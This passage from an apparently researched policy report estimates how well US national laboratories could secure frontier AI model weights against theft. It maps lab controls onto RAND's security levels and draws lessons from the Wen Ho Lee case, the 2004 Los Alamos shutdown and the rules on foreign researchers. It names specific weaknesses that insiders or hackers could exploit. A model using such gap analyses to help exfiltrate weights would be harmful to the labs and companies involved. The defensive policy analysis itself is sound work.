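| Outbound data | A hardware cap | Review before anything leaves; no published cap | Falls short |
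| Vetting | Private background checks, repeated every 13 months | Government investigations; medical and drug checks for some jobs | Exceeds |
| Working alone | Two people present, and two approvals for sensitive operations | A two-person rule mainly for weapons and nuclear material | Falls short |
| Removable media | Encrypted drives for authorised large transfers | Inventories, custodians and blocked ports | Meets on paper |
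| Software | Signed code only, with no interactive programming | Scientists write and run their own programs | Falls short |
| Chips and supply chain | Chips that protect their own memory; inspection for tampering | Checks on suppliers, but ordinary commercial AI chips | Falls short, as does every current AI data centre |
| Testing | Outside experts repeatedly try to steal the weights | Independent assessors and official attack teams | Probably meets in part; results are secret |

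DOE is best at keeping outsiders out and weaker at limiting what people and software can do once inside, which matches what auditors found at its unclassified sites. The missing controls would be difficult to add to an existing supercomputer. Weapons scientists repeatedly change and rerun simulations, and a ban on interactive programming would stop that work. People who only question a chatbot need far less freedom, so DOE could protect a model like o3 more strictly than the simulations that share its machine if it ran the model on separate hardware.

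### Whether a clearance beats anything a company can do

A government security clearance probably meets the SL5 standard for background checks. Government investigators can consult intelligence and police files that companies can't see, and federal law stops most private employers from giving polygraph tests. Even with help from security experts at the leading companies, Thiergart and colleagues concluded that private vetting was inherently limited. They based their disclosure form on the government's and think companies may need official help to vet people well enough for SL5.

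A background check is only part of the defence against insiders. Lee and Quintana both had Q clearances. The FBI already had reasons to suspect Lee, but officials left his access in place. A company that lets 30 people access its weights, checks on them every 13 months and never lets one of them work alone might be safer than a laboratory with hundreds of cleared users and no second person watching.

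Clearances are also hard to combine with AI development. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, argued that the clearance process was too slow for the industry and that companies could not replace their many foreign engineers with American citizens. As a middle course, Nevo suggests that Congress change employment law so that companies could screen staff more deeply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has rules of this kind for private nuclear operators.

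### Weights that thousands of chips read constantly

A classified document can sit in a safe until someone needs it, and a computer can log each time a person opens the electronic version. Weights in use are different. As Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, explain, a language model's chips must often load its weights and its notes on the conversation to produce each token. According to VentureBeat, each chip in one of Nvidia's current Blackwell racks can read about 8 terabytes a second from its memory. A rack has 72 chips, so for a 2-terabyte model:

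(72 × 8 terabytes per second) ÷ 2 terabytes = 288 complete readings per second

Nobody can review a log of that. Encrypting the stored file doesn't help either while the chips hold a readable copy.

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used security standards, including the NIST catalogue and the rules that RAND cites for SL3, were not designed with AI training in mind. The foundation considers them sound for ordinary data centres, but they rely on a security team being able to inspect traffic at the boundary. In a training cluster, nearly all the traffic runs between chips. It moves too fast for ordinary inspection tools, and there is often nowhere to install them.

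The foundation's other main worry is the management network, which administrators use to restart and update machines remotely. Each server has a separate processor for this, which works even when the main operating system is off. Someone who controls the network can bypass the usual file permissions, possibly on thousands of servers at once. The foundation wants operators to protect this network at their highest level, which a laboratory could do without buying new chips.

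DOE does have experience with this sort of machine. El Capitan has about 44,000 AI chips working in parallel. Guo and Tomlinson start their analysis of AI data centres from supercomputers because the two are so similar, and they draw on security guidance that NIST developed with the national laboratories. The laboratories understand the hardware well but lack rules for protecting the weights inside it separately from the rest of the system.

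On a classified machine, the air gap makes up for some of the chips' weaknesses, because a program that copies weights from the chips still has to get them out of the building. The weaknesses matter more if an administrator is dishonest or someone has tampered with the equipment. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host computer's main processor to protect their memory, and that commercial chipmakers don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. A company that puts its model on a laboratory's machine therefore has to trust the people who run it.

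### Three cases

RAND's scale was meant for whole organisations and their systems, and DOE keeps many details of its classified machines secret. The levels below are the author's estimates from public information and could easily be off by one level.

| Case | What helps | What a thief could exploit | Level (author's estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased checkpoint on Aurora or Frontier | One-time login codes; professional staff | Any project member can send it anywhere; many administrators | SL1, with some SL2 measures |
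| A company's finished model on a classified machine | Air gap, guards and clearances | A cleared administrator; a compromised delivery | SL3 overall; SL4 or better against remote hackers |
| A company training a model on DOE-hosted hardware | Depends on the machine | Constantly changing code, frequent checkpoints and outside connections | SL1 on a shared open machine; SL2 to SL3 in a restricted enclave |

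The open-science checkpoint at Argonne arguably falls short of even SL1, which includes an access log and, as far as possible, encryption of the weights. Argonne doesn't encrypt stored data or keep an audit trail of who opens it. SL2 would require the facility to track copies of the weights across its network, which neither Argonne nor Oak Ridge appears to do. The great majority of scientific files don't need this much protection.

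A laboratory could protect a single valuable model better without waiting for a new national policy. In its summary of an earlier DOE cybersecurity order, Berkeley Lab describes a system in which the contractor assesses and manages its own risks, within limits it works out with the local federal manager. A contractor that decides a checkpoint is worth protecting can move it to a restricted file system, limit outgoing transfers and log every copy, but a contractor at another laboratory is free to take none of these measures.

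OpenAI's model on Venado is the best protected of the three. An SL4-scale operation, with 100 people and a year to prepare, would probably try to recruit an insider. GAO found in 2023 that DOE did not monitor users on all its classified networks, and it is not clear that DOE does now. Without two-person control or a cap on outgoing data, one dishonest administrator with a drive might be able to steal the weights. If Los Alamos has added both controls without disclosing it, the estimate should rise to SL4.

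Even then, an SL5 rating for Venado would be hard to justify. For SL5, RAND wants protection equivalent to the rules for Top Secret intelligence held in special compartments, while the weapons laboratories do much of their computing at the Secret Restricted Data level. A Q clearance requires an investigation comparable to the one for Top Secret, but the requirements for rooms and networks that handle Secret Restricted Data may be looser.

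Training is the hardest case because the company's engineers have to keep changing things. Reflection AI, for example, is to use DOE's computers during its research projects with the department. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" on shared machines, where users want to keep their data private, a model's owner wants to protect its weights and algorithms from sabotage, and the operator has to guard against malicious code and attacks by users. They also warn that a chip can expose one user's data to the next if its memory isn't cleared.

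Laboratory staff who help with a training run may also learn the company's methods for making it work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal such methods, many of them as simple as listening to a conversation. A cap on outgoing data does not stop someone from explaining a method aloud. Better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so they could be more useful to a rival than one finished model.

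In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI companies were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with some starting work on SL4. That estimate may now be out of date. If it was about right, a company that moved its training to an ordinary open-science machine would probably make its weights easier to steal. The move would improve security only if DOE offered a restricted enclave or a classified machine, and the company would then have to work with fewer staff and make changes more slowly.

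### Would these controls have stopped Wen Ho Lee?

Lee had a clearance, worked inside the fence and used ordinary commands, so his copying is a good test of the proposals.

| Control | Effect on Lee's copying |
|---|---|
| Complete separation of classified and open networks | Would have blocked the 19 archives, but not the tape he made directly from the classified system |
| No tape drives or other removable media without special permission | Would have blocked that last tape |
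| Cap of 500,000 bits per second | Almost none |
| Two people for every sensitive transfer | Would probably have stopped him |
| No interactive programming near the protected files | Would have blocked his commands, but also his job |
| Monitoring | Detected him at the time; nobody acted |
| Shielding | None |

The cap would not have protected Lee's files because they were so small. At 500,000 bits per second, he could have transferred all 806 megabytes in about three and a half hours, and he spent nearly 40 hours on the downloads. Stretching the transfer to a year would have required a cap of about 200 bits per second, or six tokens per second. Weapons codes and small scientific models therefore need other protections.

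A two-person rule would have been the most useful because Lee did much of the copying alone, in the evenings and on weekends. It could still have failed, since the colleague who gave Lee his password might also have approved a transfer without looking at it. NIST advises rotating the people who give approvals, which makes such favours less likely.

RAND's idea of letting people use weights without being able to copy them would work for most of a model's users, who only want answers. But the engineers who train and modify a model need direct access to its weights, much as Wen Ho Lee needed to open the Los Alamos codes he maintained and copied. Any control strict enough to have stopped him would slow those engineers down too. Separated networks, locked-down drives and a two-person rule would together very likely have stopped him, and all were possible with the technology available in 1993.

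### No required level

As of early December 2026, no published federal rule appears to require a specific security level for model weights held by a national laboratory. A valuable model that is not classified, proprietary or export-controlled gets whatever protection its owner and the laboratory agree on.

The White House's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and Guo and Tomlinson wrote a draft analysis for NIST partly in response. The draft, which was open for public comment until 25 September 2026, sets no security levels. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that there are no established security standards for AI data centres yet. Even a final version would not automatically apply to DOE's classified machines, because NIST's guidelines cover national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems agree.

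DOE could require a security level in its laboratory contracts, its user agreements or the terms of Genesis awards without waiting for NIST. It could, for instance, require SL3 for any unreleased model that cost more than a certain amount to train. RAND's levels would need more precise tests before an inspector could enforce them. But the department would at least have to decide which of its models are worth protecting, which its published rules don't currently require.

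## What security rules cost the laboratories' science

If DOE required a security level for valuable models, the people who train them would spend some of their time meeting it. Critics argue that strict rules can damage security as well as science. The laboratories need good scientists to keep nuclear weapons reliable and to defend computer networks. A rule that drives those people away, or overloads them with paperwork, could leave the country with weaker research and just as many leaks. The argument is plausible, but people also use it against rules they merely find annoying, so it needs testing against actual cases.

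### After the espionage scandal

Before 1999 the weapons laboratories checked few of their foreign visitors. Freedberg's *The Science of Secrets* cites a 1997 GAO finding that Los Alamos and Sandia had obtained waivers from checking visitors' names against intelligence databases. Only 5% of visitors from "sensitive" countries went through any check. Scientists who travelled abroad had to report suspicious contacts, but a former weapons scientist told Freedberg that it would be "amazing" if even 10% filed their trip reports.

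DOE revoked the waivers and gave more polygraph tests. Edward Curran, an FBI veteran who ran the department's new counterintelligence office, put retired FBI agents in charge of counterintelligence at five laboratories. In April 1999, Richardson shut down the weapons laboratories' classified computers for 12 days, and he ordered another shutdown, for two days, in June. Victor Reis, who then ran the weapons programme, thought the first was probably the largest stoppage of scientific work in DOE's history. He added that it had uncovered things that "really required some fixing".

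The polygraph programme had the weakest evidence behind it. The National Academies reviewed the research for DOE and concluded in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) that the test was too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen employees. The main difficulty is that spies are so rare. In the study's example, a laboratory system tests 10,000 people, of whom 10 are spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, it also flags 1,598 innocent people:

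8 ÷ (8 + 1,598) ≈ 0.5%

Of every 200 people who fail the test, 199 are innocent, and an employer who suspended everyone who failed would lose a sixth of the staff. Examiners can set the test so that nearly every innocent person passes, but then eight of the ten spies also pass.

Polygraph tests can also give false reassurance, as when a contractor wrongly reported that Wen Ho Lee had passed one. DOE at first proposed to keep its polygraph programme unchanged, but in September 2003 its deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, told Congress that it would cut the number of people subject to screening from more than 20,000 to about 4,500.

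### Who stayed away

According to AIP, the Rudman panel warned in 1999 that the laboratories depended on attracting "talent from the widest possible pool", including immigrants. The prosecution of Wen Ho Lee made such recruitment harder. In 2000 two associations of Asian American academics urged Asian American scientists not to apply for jobs at the laboratories. Baker and Hamilton, who investigated the missing hard drives that year, found that the two scandals and the wildfire had badly hurt morale and productivity at Los Alamos.

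It is hard to say how many scientists the laboratories lost. Technology companies were competing hard for physicists and programmers in 2000, so a fall in applications would not by itself show that people feared unfair treatment. The laboratories also did not lose their appeal to foreigners permanently. In 2023, 2,010 of the 3,629 postdoctoral researchers (55%) at federally funded research centres held temporary visas, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Field of research of postdocs at federally funded research and development centers*. (The count includes centres that DOE does not own.) But these figures do not measure the laboratories' appeal to Asian Americans, who have citizenship and many other employers to choose from.

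### The Hamre commission

In October 2000 Richardson set up the Commission on Science and Security to study all the laboratories, including those that do only open research. John Hamre, the head of a Washington think tank, chaired the 19-member commission, which reported in May 2002 to Richardson's successor, Spencer Abraham. Witkowsky, the commission's director, summarises its main finding in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security*: DOE's practices risked both undermining its security and compromising its science.

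Scientists and security officers disagreed about what needed protecting and how much, though the members found no scientist who thought secrets unimportant and no security officer who wanted to cut scientists off from their peers. DOE had no department-wide method for settling these disagreements, so it could not compare the benefit of a new rule with the research time the rule would take. Much of the security system still relied on paper. Security spending had risen sharply, but almost none of it went to automation.

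The commission proposed matching protection to risk. DOE would first decide which assets mattered most, with help from intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Each site would then write a yearly plan, and managers would ask what an additional dollar or hour spent on a particular protection would achieve.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a new check takes ten minutes a day, and a laboratory applies it to 1,000 researchers who work 220 days a year:

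1,000 × (10 ÷ 60) × 220 ≈ 36,700 hours

That is the working time of about 20 scientists. If only 20 people can copy the file that needs protecting, checking only them takes about 730 hours and protects the file equally well.

The commission also wanted each laboratory's director to be both chief scientist and chief security officer, with control of the security budget. One person would then have to weigh security against science. The Rudman panel's plan instead gave the new weapons agency separate security chiefs. The weakness of the commission's plan is that a director under pressure to produce results may decide that the security risk is acceptable.

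It also objected to the vague category of "sensitive unclassified" information. It argued that DOE should either classify information that needed protection or control it under a law with clear definitions. Unreleased model weights now fall into a similarly vague category.

Abraham said DOE was already carrying out most of the recommendations, according to Government Executive's *Dysfunctional management at Energy undermines missions, says report*. Two years later, Los Alamos stopped nearly all its work.

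### The disks that never existed

The Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work* reports that the laboratory had already halted some operations for retraining after it lost track of ten disks. On 7 July 2004, two more classified disks seemed to have disappeared, and around the same time a laser partially blinded an undergraduate. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), laboratory officials said employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what had happened.

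The director, Peter Nanos, suspended all but critical work on 16 July, though Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) gives the date as 15 July. Managers then sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk and restarted them in stages.

| Risk | Activities | Examples | When almost all resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | By mid-August 2004 |
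| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | Late August to November 2004 |
| High | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified disks and drives | October 2004 to February 2005 |

Some dangerous work, such as explosive tests for urgent weapons projects, never stopped but stayed under special supervision until May 2005.

By mid-August 2004, reports were circulating that the two disks had never existed. DOE and the FBI both reached that conclusion. According to CBS News, someone had recorded bar codes for disks that were never made. The laboratory later disclosed that two employees had falsified an inventory sheet to show that the disks existed. The Associated Press' *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that the laboratory might have solved the mystery quickly if they had not.

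Los Alamos estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, and NNSA estimated that it cost up to $370 million. The laboratory had not recorded how employees spent their time, so both figures came from formulas. Los Alamos multiplied each unit's daily labour cost by the share of its activities that had stopped, and left out most support costs. NNSA treated a whole unit as idle until its last activity restarted, and included support costs.

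Take an imaginary unit with labour costs of $10,000 a day, where 90% of the activities restart after 30 days and the rest after 200:

Laboratory's method: $10,000 × (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 200) = $470,000

NNSA's method: $10,000 × 200 = $2,000,000

NNSA's estimate is four times as high, even without support costs. NNSA admitted that its figure was an upper limit, and GAO concluded that nobody could calculate the true cost. The government refused to reimburse about $14 million, although an official judged the length of the shutdown reasonable (SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005)). DOE also paid the University of California only $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million fee.

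The lasting damage to research seems to have been modest. The shutdown delayed work on three nuclear weapons and left scientists less time to analyse tests, but the weapons programme moved only one major delivery date. Managers told GAO that almost all programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005. The managers had an interest in saying so, and GAO's account does not cover scientists who left or ideas that nobody pursued.

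Security rules should not be blamed for the full cost of the shutdown, because the laser accident was a safety failure. Staff also found more than 3,400 safety and security problems during the shutdown, including over 400 that had to be fixed before work could restart. Still, the security side of the crisis grew out of a bookkeeping error, and Los Alamos responded by stopping hundreds of low-risk activities that had nothing to do with classified disks. The shutdown covered much more of the laboratory than the Hamre commission's approach would have, although the staged restart was closer to that approach.

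One security improvement was clearly worthwhile. By March 2005 the laboratory had destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the other 20,000 into 20 staffed vaults. But despite a shutdown that cost over $100 million, many USB ports on its classified computers remained open, and Jessica Quintana used one in 2006.

### Foreign researchers under the 2026 order

The most contested rules now concern foreign researchers. Since 15 April 2025, the law has barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three weapons laboratories. It exempts permanent residents, and the energy secretary can grant waivers case by case, according to Ambrose (2024).

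The Department of Energy's order *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (31 March 2026) repeats the ban without mentioning permanent residents. For each waiver, the secretary or the NNSA administrator must certify to Congress that admitting the person serves national security. The order also covers unclassified work at the other laboratories, including remote access to DOE's information and technology. Foreign researchers must supply their full employment history since age 18, and a US citizen must approve each request.

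A stricter process applies to people from "countries of risk", which in early 2025 were the same four. It covers anyone born in one of them who is not an American citizen, so a Canadian born in Shanghai would count. If the person wants to work on a restricted technology, the request goes through these steps:

1. The laboratory checks the topic against DOE's Science and Technology Risk Matrix.
2. The local DOE field office decides whether to continue. If it does not agree, the request ends there.
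3. A written justification explains how the United States would benefit.
4. DOE's counterintelligence office carries out extra vetting.
5. An under secretary makes the final decision.

Geraldine Richmond, DOE's under secretary for science until January 2025, explains in *Testimony of Dr. Geraldine Richmond* (2025) that the matrix rates topics red, yellow or green, with red the riskiest. The matrix is meant for technologies that classification and export controls don't cover, so it comes close to the risk-based system that the Hamre commission wanted.

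DOE recommends filing approval requests at least 45 days ahead if they require a database check. In late 2025, Berkeley Lab warned its staff that approvals for people from sensitive countries could take up to 60 days, and suggested postponing some visits and events. A visitor can usually wait two months, but a laboratory trying to hire an AI researcher may lose the person to a company in that time.

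### How many people a wider ban would affect

About 40,000 foreign citizens received access to the laboratories in fiscal 2023, of whom more than 8,000 were Chinese or Russian, AIP reports. For fiscal 2025, the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026) gives DOE's figures for Chinese citizens:

| Type of access | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Short visits | 1,900 |
| Long research assignments | 1,300 |
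| Employment | 2,100 |
| Use of research facilities, in person or remotely | More than 5,000 |

The last row counts occasions, so one person may appear many times, and adding the rows together would give a meaningless total. The 2,100 employees would be less than 2% of DOE's roughly 120,000 contractor staff in 2022. Their share of researchers must be higher, since the 120,000 include guards, technicians and people who clean up old nuclear sites.

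The proposed GATE Act would extend the ban to all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the list of countries. Senators introduced a version in March 2025, and Democrats were blocking it in committee by June 2026, according to Senator Mike Lee's office in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). The Washington Free Beacon nevertheless expected broad support from both parties for a House version in August (*Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs*, 2026). That version would cancel existing access. The energy secretary could grant a waiver if the benefits outweighed the risks, and would have to tell Congress within 30 days. Any version not enacted by the end of the congressional term in January 2027 will lapse.

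Supporters of a ban doubt that vetting can work. In a letter published in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), 11 senators gave three reasons: DOE receives more Chinese applicants than it can vet, China hides researchers' links to the Communist Party, and China can force even honest scientists to hand over information. Han reports that Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary for science, has proposed a ban with exceptions. According to MeriTalk, he complains that DOE's orders give officials and laboratory staff too much discretion.

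DOE's head of counterintelligence, Jay Tilden, disagrees with the senators. In *Testimony of Jay Tilden*, Tilden (2025) called for strategies tailored to risk in place of "blanket prohibitions" and said that attracting the world's best scientists was crucial to winning the race in AI. He works for the department that employs these researchers, but his job is catching spies, so his opposition carries some weight. He also partly conceded the senators' first point by calling for stronger vetting programmes and better tools.

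Their third point is the strongest, because no background check can show what a government will later demand of someone. But it matters only if the person has something that government would want. China gains little by forcing a physicist to hand over results that will appear in a journal in six months, but it would gain more from an unreleased AI model.

A ban would also not have covered Wen Ho Lee or Quintana, who were American citizens with Q clearances, and it would not stop remote hackers. Waivers would be hard to handle well, too. If the secretary considered one for each of the 3,400 Chinese employees and long-term researchers counted in 2025, that would mean about 14 decisions every working day for a year. The secretary would probably refuse most of the waivers or approve them without much thought.

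### AI staff and Genesis users

Tilden told Congress that the risk matrix includes AI, although DOE's order does not list the restricted topics. The laboratories cannot easily replace foreign specialists. In the 2023 survey, 96 of the 188 postdoctoral researchers in computer and information sciences held temporary visas. They come from many countries, so a ban on five countries would remove only some of them, but others might conclude that their own country could be banned next.

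The rules treat employees and outside users differently. If Argonne wants to hire a Chinese citizen to work on a restricted AI topic, the request has to go through the matrix review and up to an under secretary. If the same person works at an American university and wants to train a model on Aurora under a user agreement, DOE still has to complete a database check first, but the matrix review does not apply because the order exempts researchers who use the Office of Science's shared facilities. This exemption makes sense for most experiments, which end in a publication, but less so for an unreleased model, since the user could produce a checkpoint as valuable as the employee's and send it almost anywhere.

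The effect of the rules on the Genesis Mission depends largely on whether a project counts as sensitive. The order exempts information that a team has documented it will publish, unless the subject is restricted. A foreign student on a university team might therefore need no approval for one project and a two-month review for another. The Genesis Open Models Initiative sets new deadlines about every three months, so such a review could take up most of a round.

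The 11 senators presented their proposal as a way to protect the Genesis Mission, and wanted it to cover laboratory "information, or technology" as well as the sites. That wording could exclude Chinese students from the universities' Genesis projects even if they never visited a laboratory. The proposal would not keep Genesis-Science-1 from China once Arcee publishes the weights. Before then, it could help protect only the checkpoints that DOE or its laboratories hold.

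### Cheap controls and expensive procedures

Complaints about lost productivity deserve some suspicion, because the laboratories have used similar arguments to avoid rules they needed. Los Alamos and Sandia went years without properly checking visitors. In 2005 GAO described a long-standing attitude at Los Alamos that safety precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary.

Some of the best controls barely interfere with scientists' work. The laboratory evidently didn't need the 15,000 disks and drives it destroyed. Few people need to plug a memory stick into a classified computer, and those who do can ask someone to unlock a port. A useful test of a rule is whether it removes someone's ability to reach or copy a secret, or only adds a step.

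| Rule | Does it reduce access to secrets? | Cost to science |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking unused ports | Yes | Very low |
| Keeping classified disks in a few vaults | Yes | Low |
| Checking visitors' names before they arrive | Only if officials act on what they find | Weeks of delay |
| Barring citizens of certain countries | Yes, but only theirs | High where they have rare skills |
| Polygraph screening | Rarely | High for the innocent people who fail |
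| Recording a bar code for each disk | No | Low until the records are wrong |

A rule that only adds a step can still be useful. An accurate inventory helps a laboratory notice a theft, and a visitor record helps investigators later. But such rules work only if people fill in the forms honestly and someone reads them. At Los Alamos in 2004, the falsified inventory sheet prolonged the confusion.

DOE is revising many of its rules. In August 2026, *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) announced updated operating directives for all the department's laboratories, plants and sites. The department could use the revision to drop forms that nobody reads and spend the time saved on controlling who can copy valuable files.
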